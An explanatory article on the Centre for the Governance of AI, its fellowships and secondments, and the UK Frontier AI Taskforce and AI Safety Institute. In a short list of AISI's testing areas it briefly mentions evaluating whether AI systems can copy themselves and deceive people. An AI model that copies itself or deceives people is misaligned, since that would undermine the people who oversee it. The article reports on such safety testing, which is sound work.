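# Oxford AI governance alumni in the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

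## GovAI and the British government's AI bodies

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit that began at Oxford University. It studies how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence and trains people to work on the subject. In 2023 the British government set up a team to test the most advanced AI systems for dangers, and that November it turned the team into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the first state body of its kind. Some people who had worked or trained at GovAI joined the government's effort, a few as employees and others on loan.

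GovAI lives on donations, AISI is part of a government department, and neither controls the other. The connection between them runs through people.

### GovAI's start at Oxford

GovAI's annual reports trace its start to 2016, when a small research group on the global politics of AI formed at Yale University. A second group, the Governance of AI Program, started at Oxford in 2017. GovAI's website instead says that Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor in the international politics of AI at Oxford, founded it in 2018. Jade Leung, now AISI's chief technology officer, helped him found and lead GovAI.

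The new centre was part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. FHI studied large questions about humanity's future, including human extinction. AI governance was a tiny field at the time, and British politicians who discussed AI mostly worried about biased algorithms, privacy and social media.

GovAI left the university in 2021 because DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his position there. Its leaders chose to turn it into an independent non-profit, partly because this would lower administrative costs and most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI, and its new acting director, Ben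 Garfinkel, was an FHI research fellow who had belonged to the original Yale group.

In 2023, the year that matters most here, GovAI was independent of Oxford but not yet a fully separate organisation. For its first years outside the university it had a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, an established charity that gave it a legal home and handled its administration. GovAI completed its separation from Effective Ventures and set up its own legal entities in the United States and Britain in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

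Dafoe stayed on as president and sat on the advisory board while he worked at DeepMind. This immediately drew the objection that an organisation that studies how states should regulate AI companies would have an employee of one of them near the top. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of related decisions, and that it took no money from private companies. Dafoe left the board in 2024.

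### Money and effective altruism

GovAI was small in 2023. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) records that it spent $3.9 million that year, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads and about $200,000 on travel and venues. By May 2024 its team had 25 people, including researchers on one-year visits and the staff who ran the office.

Most of GovAI's money came from a few donors. The largest was Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts Open Philanthropy's grants up to July 2022 at nearly $3 million, compared with just over $600,000 from the next donor on its list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the spring of 2024 GovAI was about to secure a further commitment from Open Philanthropy that would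 cover most of its expenses for two years. GovAI's managers saw this dependence as a weakness and planned to hire a fundraiser to find other donors.

Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures both grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them give to global health or animal welfare. Others think that preventing catastrophes, including those from advanced AI, deserves priority because so many present and future lives depend on it. This second group funded much of the early work on AI governance, years before governments took an interest. Admirers credit it with foresight, while critics object that it draws attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI already causes.

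GovAI is tied to the effective altruism movement through its main funder, its fiscal sponsor and its early office, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Charities in the movement also recommend it to donors, as Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Support work to ensure that artificial intelligence is used safely* shows. These ties don't establish what any particular researcher believes, since a person could take a GovAI fellowship for the training or the contacts. GovAI's presence on a civil servant's CV is therefore poor evidence of that person's philosophy.

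GovAI has since grown considerably. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists spending of $11.9 million in 2025 and 40 full-time staff at the end of that year. Its funders still included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to central London, partly to be closer to policymakers.

### From white paper to Taskforce

The British government initially held back from regulating AI. Rishi Sunak became prime minister in the autumn of 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 his ministers published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) that left AI to existing regulators, each in its own sector, and proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They noted that systems like ChatGPT might strain this arrangement but called specific action on them "premature". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie,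 Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the shift that followed. It is a useful history but an insider's account, since all three wrote it at GovAI and Markus Anderljung had spent time in the Cabinet Office in 2022.

That spell was a secondment, a temporary loan of a worker to another organisation. In 2023 GovAI also seconded people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. Sunak had created DSIT that February.

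The Taskforce also dates from that spring. Ministers mentioned it in March, in an update of their foreign and security policy, and funded it on 24 April. The UK government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that companies train on huge quantities of text, images and other data. The £100 million was roughly thirty times what GovAI spent in 2023, though the comparison is inexact because the money was start-up funding, not an annual budget.

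The April plan aimed mainly to give Britain its own "sovereign" AI capabilities and to get businesses and public services to adopt AI, rather than to test its safety. Ministers promised the first pilots in public services within six months. The plan included safety largely as a way to make people confident enough to use AI.

The emphasis changed within weeks. At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three had met Sunak that month and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead an international summit on the subject. Sunak announced one in June.

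On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and a venture capital fund, and since 2018 he had co-written a yearly review of progress in AI. In March he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and his first job was safety research before the summit. He agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. By then leading AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

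### Frontier AI and its evaluation

On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models and those expected to surpass them. UKTN (2023) reported that the government used the term more narrowly, for "highly capable foundation models" with dangerous capabilities that could "severely threaten public safety and global security".

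That wording resembles the definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper Anderljung and 23 co-authors had published in July 2023. The paper applied the term to models whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. The resemblance suggests that ideas GovAI helped to develop were circulating in Whitehall. It is weak evidence that people from GovAI had joined the government, since the co-authors also came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, and civil servants could have read the paper without hiring anyone who wrote it.

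The renamed Taskforce's main task was to evaluate AI models, which means running structured tests of what they can do or how they behave. For example, to learn whether a model could help an attacker break into computers, testers can give it increasingly difficult hacking problems and record how far it gets. AI companies ran such tests on their own products, but the Taskforce argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party also had to develop them, since the companies were otherwise "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

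A neutral tester needs staff who understand the models, and the government had almost none. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, and by his count only one was a frontier AI researcher.

### The summit and the institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, the week before the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. Nine leading AI companies also agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024).

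On the summit's second day, the government launched AISI and published its functions. The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. She gave several reasons for doing the work inside government: companies' own safety research followed no common standard, tests that touched on national security needed very sensitive knowledge and could expose private firms to legal trouble, and ministers could not make good policy on a technology they did not understand. AISI would not be a regulator or decide the government's rules, but she expected its research to inform policy in Britain and abroad.

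The institute took over only part of the Taskforce's remit. Markson (2023) explained in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that safety research and evaluations went to AISI, while DSIT kept the work on new uses of AI in the public sector and on Britain's wider AI capabilities. The work DSIT kept had been the Taskforce's main aim in April.

By February 2024 AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun to test companies' models before release. Hogarth listed four areas of testing:

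- misuse, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks;
- effects on individuals and society;
- the ability of AI systems to act on their own, including to copy themselves and deceive people;
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models.

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour kept the AI Safety Institute, which the previous government had founded, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the OECD, the change broadened the institute's mandate beyond its original work on frontier models to include AI-enabled threats to cybersecurity and hostile uses of AI. The institute remains part of DSIT and now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

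### Alumni, and what "Oxford" means

In this section, "GovAI alumni" means people who held a post, fellowship or visiting position at GovAI, including when it was part of FHI. GovAI often uses "alumni" only for people who have finished one of its two main fellowship and visiting programmes: the Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month research placement for people new to the field, and the Research Scholar programme, a one-year visiting position. The wider definition also covers former staff, including Leung, the most senior case, and people who worked in Whitehall on secondment while still attached to GovAI.

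Being a GovAI affiliate or writing a paper with GovAI's researchers does not by itself make someone an alumnus. GovAI's *Team* page lists more than two dozen affiliates and adjunct fellows, most of whom work elsewhere. Some of them count as alumni because they once held posts at GovAI. Elizabeth Seger, for instance, is now an affiliate but was previously a Research Scholar.

"Oxford" causes more confusion, because at least four separate things in this story carry the name:

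- GovAI itself, which belonged to the university until 2021 and was merely located in the city from then until 2025.
- FHI, which housed GovAI but also employed many people who had nothing to do with it.
- The university's science departments. Yarin Gal, who became the Taskforce's research director in 2023, heads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. Chris Summerfield, who joined AISI as a research director in early 2024, is a professor of cognitive neuroscience.
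- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a newer research programme inside the university and separate from GovAI.

The last of these, the Oxford Martin initiative, is the easiest to confuse with GovAI, partly because the two share people. Robert Trager leads GovAI's work on international governance and also co-directs the initiative, according to the acknowledgements in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Gal and Summerfield are the people most likely to be miscounted as GovAI alumni. Both are Oxford academics who took senior jobs in the government's AI bodies, but they came from the university's laboratories rather than from GovAI, which is a small non-profit.

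In just over six months, between the April press release and the launch of AISI, a unit meant largely to promote British AI became a safety-testing institute with access to the leading companies' models. Its department had started the summer with a single frontier researcher. GovAI had spent years training people for this kind of work, which raises the questions of who among them went into government and whether the government would have moved as fast without them.

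## How the fellowships and research posts trained people

GovAI first trained people by employing them. At the end of 2020, when it was still part of FHI, GovAI reported a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. It also hosted senior visitors and had a Governance of AI Fellowship, an earlier scheme for people entering the field. Dafoe co-wrote most of the academic papers GovAI listed for that year. Junior researchers probably learned the way doctoral students do, by working on a paper with someone more experienced.

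Much of this early research was far removed from a civil servant's work. GovAI's researchers wrote about provocation between states, China's AI industry and a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to share extremely large profits with the rest of the world. A 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Dafoe was closer to the Taskforce's later work. They asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse the technology or people who would defend against them. In 2023 Shevlane was the first author of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which covers the kind of testing that became the Taskforce's main job.

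In its review of 2021, GovAI said that leaving the university had given it more freedom to hire and to design programmes, and that it hoped to do more to build up the field. Garfinkel also thanked the people already working in AI governance, many of whom had retrained, moved across the world or given up better-paid work to enter the field. The Seasonal Fellowship reduced some of these sacrifices.

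### Applying for a fellowship

GovAI runs the fellowship twice a year, in winter and summer. In its call for the 2024 summer cohort, *Summer Fellowship 2024*, GovAI invited people who were early in their careers or new to AI governance, from any country and from subjects as different as history and computer science. It set no degree requirement, but expected the most promising candidates to have done graduate study or research in a related area.

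Selectors looked for clear and even-handed writing, useful expertise, and good judgement about which research questions were worthwhile and feasible. They also assessed "team fit", which covered openness to feedback, comfort in admitting uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career in AI governance rather than just in spending three months in Oxford.

Applicants made a written submission, then took a paid remote work test, and then had an interview. The process took about three months from the deadline. For the summer 2023 cohort, GovAI closed applications on 15 January, planned work tests for February and interviews for March, and promised decisions in April. The government had not yet announced the Taskforce when applications closed, so nobody in that cohort can have applied with a job there in mind.

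Competition for places was stiff in 2023 and much stiffer in 2024. GovAI counted 670 applicants in 2023 and hosted 24 fellows, or about one place for every 28 applicants. In 2024 it counted 9,700 applicants and hosted 36 fellows, or about one place for every 270. These ratios are rough because people apply months before a cohort starts, so some of each year's applicants were applying for the following year. GovAI also said that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies fewer than 100 applicants at the start of that period. The fellows who had finished by the time the Taskforce started hiring therefore came mostly from the smaller, earlier rounds.

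### Three months in Oxford

A fellow in the 2024 summer cohort received £9,000, help with travel to Oxford, a desk in GovAI's office and lunch on weekdays. GovAI could sponsor visas. The post was full-time and in person.

Fellows spent the first week or two exploring topics, then settled on a research proposal with advice from their mentors and from Garfinkel. Each had a primary mentor on the GovAI team and was introduced to other people with relevant expertise, usually affiliates or former fellows. The research manager, Emma Bluemke, helped each fellow decide whether a journal article, a report or a blog post would be most useful to them.

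Fellows spent the rest of their time on research, broken up by seminars, meetings where researchers presented unfinished work, and question-and-answer sessions with people who already worked in AI governance. They also discussed possible next jobs with GovAI's staff. When Bluemke began running the fellowship, it was a cohort of four with very little structure. According to GovAI, she developed a programme with regular question sessions, career-planning advice and opportunities for hands-on policy work during her roughly two years in charge. She left for Anthropic in early 2024.

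The programme grew from that first cohort of four to 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023. In the spring of 2024 GovAI planned to host 37 that year, and 36 came. Supervision was one limit on further growth, because a fellow needs a mentor who knows the subject and has time to read drafts. GovAI expected to need more outside supervisors to train larger cohorts quickly.

A three-month fellowship could teach someone to frame a policy question and defend an answer in front of specialists. It would not turn a political scientist into a machine-learning engineer, and the Taskforce needed engineers to build and run its tests. Fellows with engineering skills had mostly learned them beforehand. By its 2024 call for applications, GovAI was saying it particularly wanted more researchers with strong technical backgrounds.

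In early 2023 GovAI also tried out an eight-week Policy Programme of guided reading, workshops and seminars. It was for current and future policy staff in the United States, so it has little bearing on who joined the UK government.

### What people worked on

GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022), *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) and *Summer Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up* (2023) all describe fellows from various disciplines, some of whom took on subjects entirely new to them while others extended work they had already begun. For those continuing earlier work, the fellowship was more like a research grant with good colleagues than a course.

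The range of subjects is clearest from GovAI's list of more than 60 publications and other outputs between January 2023 and March 2024. The list mixes the work of fellows, scholars, permanent staff and outside co-authors, so it gives a picture of the place where fellows trained rather than a tally of what they wrote. Several items deal with problems that the Taskforce and AISI soon faced:

- Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access outside researchers need to a company's model in order to study it properly.
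- Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett evaluated a scheme under which AI developers would coordinate pauses on the basis of evaluations.
- Leonie Koessler and Schuett reviewed methods of risk assessment from other safety-critical industries and considered how AI companies could use them.
- Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone proposed a system for sharing information about foundation models in Britain.

Bucknall, Alaga and Koessler were all Research Scholars by May 2024. The question Bucknall and Trager studied mattered in practice to AISI, whose staff could run informative tests on a model before its release only if the developer gave them access on suitable terms.

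GovAI's researchers also wrote about subjects of no obvious use to the British government, such as Chinese language models, the data-centre industry, and economic growth after the arrival of AI that matches human abilities. Even where their subjects matched the government's work, the overlap is weak evidence that either needed the other. Civil servants who had promised to test frontier models would have had to work out how to get access to them whether or not anyone in Oxford had thought about the problem. Someone who had already spent months on it could save them time, but only if that person joined them or they read the paper.

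### A year as a Research Scholar

GovAI hosted 13 Research Scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024. A full year gave scholars time for several projects and for work other than research. Ben Clifford, who had founded a start-up and run sales teams, wrote an explainer on preventing AI misuse. He also worked with the British government on the AI Safety Summit and AISI, and managed production of an international scientific report on AI safety. Koessler helped write GovAI's response to a consultation by the American standards agency.

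GovAI seems to have let its first scholars work largely on their own. In 2024 it was considering giving scholars more guidance, formal teaching and closer ties to its existing research teams. Some scholars went on secondment to government.

Many of them were not beginners. Of the nine scholars listed in May 2024, Koessler had worked for the German government and Claire Dennis had been an American diplomat. Oliver Ritchie, who later co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, had advised Treasury ministers on subjects including tax reform and the response to COVID-19. He already knew how Whitehall worked, but a year at GovAI could teach him a good deal about AI.

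The step above scholar was a staff research post. Staff researchers led lines of work, advised governments and answered official consultations. Some scholars stayed on in these posts. Two of the nine scholars from May 2024 are now on GovAI's staff, John Halstead as director of research and Alan Chan as a senior research fellow.

### Lennart Heim's two years

Lennart Heim held all three kinds of post. He arrived as a winter fellow with what GovAI called "limited experience", then became a Research Scholar and later a staff researcher. After about two years he left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. GovAI described him as "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts".

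Heim studied compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which are easier to find and count than software or data, so a government might use them to track who is building powerful AI. With Janet Egan, Heim proposed requiring companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers are, much as banks do. The American government was exploring such a rule by 2024. Heim also co-wrote papers on trends in AI hardware, the data-centre industry and cloud providers as intermediaries for regulation.

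GovAI credited his work with shaping AI policy in the United States and Britain, and policymakers regularly asked for his advice. He advised them from outside government, and next went to work for RAND rather than the British government. He is now also a professor at RAND's graduate school.

The route through fellowships and research posts worked quickly for Heim, but his career doesn't show how the average fellow fared. Organisations advertise their best results, and two years of growing demand for experts on AI chips would have helped anyone who already knew the subject.

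### Where fellows and scholars went next

GovAI's evidence on later careers is thin. In its report on 2023, it wrote that former fellows had taken full-time jobs in government, "including at the UK AI Safety Institute", and at think tanks and leading AI companies, but it gave no numbers for any of these. The call for a later programme, GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, also listed the institute among the places where people had gone, without a number.

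In a passage about the value of the Research Scholar programme, GovAI singled out three members of the first cohort. One led a team at Demos, a British think tank. Another, almost certainly Heim, headed a major line of work at RAND. A third had founded an organisation to arrange talks between American and Chinese researchers. These were impressive jobs for people who had recently left a visiting post, but none was in government. If several of the first scholars had gone to the Taskforce or AISI, GovAI would probably have said so there.

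GovAI also surveyed its fellows, who overwhelmingly found the programme valuable, above all for the expertise and contacts they gained. GovAI reported that respondents to its first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, estimated on average that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. The impact estimate is especially uncertain because respondents had to compare a career that had barely started with the one they would have had without the fellowship. The programme had also paid and taught many of them and introduced them to possible employers, which may have made their answers more favourable.

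Response rates matter too, and GovAI gave none. MATS (2024), which trains people for technical research on AI safety, reported that 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four rounds, answered its survey. Of these, 78% were doing research on alignment or control, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to limit the damage if they don't. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing such research, the share among all alumni of those rounds would be about 36%. The true share is probably higher, but how much higher can't be determined from the survey alone.

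Some evidence comes from outside GovAI. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, 118 of them from GovAI. His preliminary estimate was that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high, and Clay replied that he had worked quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work. His data also left out anyone who hadn't mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less likely to mention one. The estimate doesn't separate GovAI from the other programmes, or the civil service from other employers.

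Clay's data show how hard it is to credit a career to one programme. Of the 118 GovAI profiles, 24 listed at least one other fellowship, and he found 13 direct links between GovAI and ERA, another AI fellowship. A former fellow on ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page describes that programme's "big counterfactual impact". Both organisations could accurately list someone who did both fellowships as a success.

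Selection is the larger difficulty. GovAI chose people who wrote well, had relevant knowledge and already meant to work on AI. Many would have found jobs in the field anyway, particularly in 2023, when governments and companies suddenly wanted them. Jamie Bernardi, for example, a winter fellow in 2024, had already co-founded an education charity, BlueDot Impact, and run its course on AI safety, according to *Jamie Bernardi*, a profile by IAPS, the think tank where he took his next fellowship. He was already working in the field when he started at GovAI, though the fellowship may well have improved his work. While there, he co-wrote a paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI.

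A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who were interviewed and narrowly missed a place. The two groups would be similar in ability and ambition, so a difference in their later careers would be decent evidence of the fellowship's effect. GovAI presumably knows who these applicants were, but it has published no such comparison. Without one, or even a count of where fellows went, nobody can work out what share of them entered government or how many of those would have done so without GovAI.

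### Too late for the first months

The fellowship dates are a firmer limit on what the programmes can explain. The winter 2023 fellows had finished by the time Hogarth took over the Taskforce in June. GovAI published its round-up of that fellowship on 17 May, shortly after it ended. If the summer fellows kept to the same months as the 2024 cohort, they were occupied in Oxford from June to August, while he was recruiting his first staff. GovAI published the round-up of their work on 13 December, six weeks after the Bletchley summit.

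If the 24 fellows of 2023 divided about evenly between winter and summer, around two dozen people had completed the Seasonal Fellowship since the start of 2022, in time to join the Taskforce at the outset. Some of them already had other jobs or had returned to their studies, and some from abroad may not have had the right to work in Britain. One-year scholars who started in 2023 would normally have finished in 2024, so unless they cut their year short, they could work in Whitehall in summer 2023 only on secondment. Most of the people GovAI took on in 2023 were therefore still in training, or had only just finished, when the Taskforce made its first hires.

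## Secondments from research centres into government

Secondments let the government temporarily borrow GovAI staff who were partway through a research post. GovAI lent Anderljung, its former deputy director, to the Cabinet Office in 2022 and other people to DSIT in 2023.

### Hiring without a competition

The law requires departments to advertise Civil Service jobs publicly and to appoint the best candidate, but it lets the independent Civil Service Commission make exceptions. Under the Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), departments may bring in outsiders on secondment for up to two years without a competition. They need the Commission's approval for a longer secondment, for a second one within 12 months of the first, and for any appointment at director level or above. They also need it for anyone on a director's salary, even if the home employer pays all of it.

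The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, a set of guidance and model contracts from 2020, allows a department to approach someone with "very specialised skills" directly and, if their employer agrees, take them on without advertising the post. Secondees go through the same checks as permanent recruits, except that the Civil Service's nationality rules don't apply to people who remain employed by an outside organisation. That suited GovAI, which recruited from any country, although a secondee still needs the right to work in Britain.

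AI was an obvious field for such secondments. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* lists it as an example of a subject in which the service "simply struggles to recruit".

### Who pays and who directs the work

The lending organisation usually keeps the secondee on its payroll and bills the department. According to the Civil Service, the department typically reimburses basic pay, national insurance and pension contributions. The model contract for people coming into government covers salary and pension contributions, plus VAT. The Civil Service advises departments not to pay for bonuses.

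The research centre and the department can agree on other terms, including a loan that costs the department nothing. Research councils, learned societies or universities fund many secondments of academics, according to *Government and academia*, a series of case studies by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. If a charity did the same, its donors would be paying for work inside a government department. GovAI's report on 2023 does not give the financial terms of its secondments, so it's unclear whether taxpayers or GovAI's donors paid for them.

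Under the model contract, secondees work under the department's supervision, follow its reasonable instructions and cannot make commitments on its behalf without written approval. They may not work for the lender during the secondment unless the contract includes an exception, such as for a training course. The lender still reviews their performance, with comments from the department, and handles any disciplinary case. Either side can end the arrangement by giving notice. A secondee can draft a paper or argue for a policy, but ministers and permanent officials decide whether to adopt it.

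Departments use secondments to fill staffing gaps, teach officials new methods or bring in a specialist for a project. The Institute for Government cites an evaluation of one fellowship scheme, which found that officials came to trust the academics working beside them, brought them problems and heard their objections to established habits. The research centre later gets back someone who understands how policy is made and knows some of the people who make it. DSIT offers participants in its own fellowship the chance to learn how to "engage effectively with government" and build networks across the Civil Service. Such contacts are valuable to an organisation that exists to influence AI policy, which is one reason outsiders may distrust the arrangement.

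### Conflicts of interest

Secondees must observe the Civil Service Code and the Official Secrets Acts. Their home research centre must not ask them for confidential government information, during the secondment or later. The Business Appointment Rules may also restrict which jobs they take after government service.

The UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service* requires anyone joining on secondment to declare relevant outside interests before the department confirms the arrangement. These include shares, previous jobs, voluntary roles, political activity and the interests of close relatives and friends. The current version dates from November 2024, after the secondments from GovAI, so the rules at the time may have differed in detail.

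The guidance separates three kinds of conflict:

- An actual conflict exists when a present interest could impair an official's judgement.
- A potential conflict could do so in future.
- A perceived conflict is one that a reasonable person might think exists.

A department must remove an actual conflict of interest, for instance by taking the person off the work or having them sell an investment. It may tolerate a potential or perceived conflict if it takes precautions such as closer monitoring. The line manager normally decides, and must consider how the decision would look to a judge or a member of the public.

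This system relies on secondees to be candid and on managers to recognise why an interest matters. A manager in 2023 might not have known which AI research groups were close to which companies. Departments must publish the relevant interests of their board members and the paid outside work of senior officials, but the guidance does not require this for more junior specialists. Outsiders often cannot check how a department handled a secondee's ties.

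### Markus Anderljung at the Cabinet Office

Markus Anderljung was a Senior AI Policy Specialist at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. His profile at CNAS, an American security think tank, and his biography on GovAI's website both describe him as advising on "the UK's regulatory approach to AI". Neither gives the months he spent there or names a document he worked on.

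Anderljung is known to have been at the Cabinet Office in 2022, in the middle of a run of government papers that favoured light regulation. In the *National AI Strategy* of 2021, Boris Johnson's government still held that existing regulators should oversee the uses of AI. It also promised to consider two alternatives, removing some existing rules or creating new ones that applied across all sectors. The strategy dealt mainly with bias, transparency and jobs, though a section near the end proposed future work on catastrophic risks, according to Ritchie and colleagues.

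The paper he is most likely to have influenced is *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, from July 2022. In it, the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", to coordinate with one another, and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens on business. The government again proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

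Anderljung argued nearly the opposite a year later. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which he co-wrote, argued for regulating the development of the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to contain once a model is widely available. The paper proposed an initial set of safety standards and considered giving supervisors enforcement powers and requiring developers to hold licences.

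One passage in the July 2022 paper did lean towards the later approach. The government said it would explore whether it needed new institutions to oversee the whole system and "anticipate future challenges". Someone worried about future models could have suggested that wording, but so could any official who had noticed that several regulators would be dealing with the same technology.

Anderljung also worked outside the two bodies that published the paper, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Johnson resigned that summer, his successor Liz Truss lasted 49 days, and Sunak took over in the autumn. Sunak's ministers kept the same approach in their March 2023 white paper.

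Anderljung may not have pressed for a frontier focus in 2022, since the phrase "frontier AI regulation" only became common in 2023. If he did, the government did not adopt one that year. It changed its approach in May and June 2023, after the heads of the leading AI companies had met Sunak. No published account of the secondment connects his work there to this change, though the secondment could still have helped GovAI later by teaching it how officials thought about regulation and whom to approach.

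Anderljung returned to GovAI, where he has since been head of policy and led research. He also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. His government experience remained useful to GovAI and other policymakers, but the Cabinet Office did not gain a permanent AI specialist.

### GovAI's secondments to DSIT in 2023

GovAI mentioned its next secondments in its report on 2023, where it wrote that it had supported DSIT with "implementation capacity through secondments" and produced memos for British policymakers. It gave no names, dates or teams for these placements.

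The plural implies at least two secondments from GovAI to DSIT. There can't have been many, because GovAI was so small, and none can have lasted all of 2023, because DSIT was created only that February. Ben Clifford, the Research Scholar who worked with the government on the summit and AISI, may have been one of the secondees, but he could have done that work without being seconded.

The phrase "implementation capacity" suggests that GovAI's secondees were there more to carry out decisions than to advise on them. In its first year, DSIT was building up the Taskforce, preparing an international summit and handling responses to its white paper. The secondees could have worked on any of these, so they should not be counted as Taskforce staff. The Taskforce had secondees from other organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project.

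Official records should contain the missing details. Under the model contract, the secondee and the lender agree that the department may disclose the secondee's name, the employer, the nature of the work and the sums paid. The department might do this in answer to a parliamentary question or a freedom of information request, subject to data protection law. Departments also have to tell the Civil Service Commission how many inward secondments they make, although a total would not show which secondees came from GovAI. The Institute for Government found too little data to tell how many researchers go into government this way. GovAI's omission of the names is therefore weak evidence that anyone meant to hide them.

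DSIT had an organised route for outside experts, the Expert Exchange Programme, which it launched in April 2023, the month ministers funded the Taskforce. The programme later added a 12-month, part-time fellowship for established researchers, and its staff also help other teams arrange individual secondments. The Institute for Government's examples of the programme's partners include the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade body techUK, but not GovAI. GovAI's secondments were probably one-off arrangements.

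People the Institute interviewed said secondments can go wrong when staff in the host team move on, nobody explains how the Civil Service works, or the department has no time to manage the newcomer. The Institute found these problems more common in one-off placements. All of them were likely in a new department with an urgent programme, where a researcher could easily lose several weeks of a short secondment to learning how to get a document approved. But such a department could also give a capable extra person real work quickly.

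GovAI wrote that its memos and secondments had enabled it to engage with British policymaking and with the international efforts Britain was leading. This is an ordinary benefit for an organisation that lends staff, and it means GovAI had a stake in the relationship beyond helping a short-staffed department.

### Jess Whittlestone's planned secondment

In September 2023 Politico reported that Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), would work at DSIT on secondment one day a week. CLTR is a London think tank on extreme risks and is separate from GovAI. GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* lists her as an affiliate, but her secondment was from CLTR. Her earlier posts were at Cambridge, where she was deputy director of a research programme on AI.

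She was well qualified for it. She had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with Anderljung and others. She and Mulani had also proposed an information-sharing system for the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which had published the March white paper with DSIT, so she had already thought about what the department needed to know.

The part-time arrangement made conflicts of interest harder to manage. The model contract's ban on working for the lender makes sense for a full-time secondee, but Whittlestone would still have her job at CLTR, which tried to influence the same government's AI policy. She would have to keep anything confidential she learned at DSIT out of that work.

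### Can groups with ties to AI companies lend impartial staff?

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, objected that organisations with ties to AI companies cannot supply government with impartial staff. His objection is also relevant to GovAI, whose president, Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation in 2021, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. GovAI also listed Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its former fellows' employers. The Taskforce was preparing to test all three companies' models.

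GovAI refuses company money, which addresses the charge of paid influence but doesn't remove subtler pressures. A researcher may hesitate, perhaps without noticing, to recommend something that would anger a former colleague or a possible future employer.

Civil Service rules cover the lender's ties as well as the secondee's own. The service wants to be sure that a secondment avoids conflicts, "whether due to your current organisation or any outside interests". It treats most conflicts as problems to manage case by case, while Kemp's objection would rule out some lenders altogether. Case-by-case precautions work well against a specific interest, such as shares in one company, but they do much less about a shared outlook, because a secondee can't withdraw from every discussion in which their colleagues and the companies agree.

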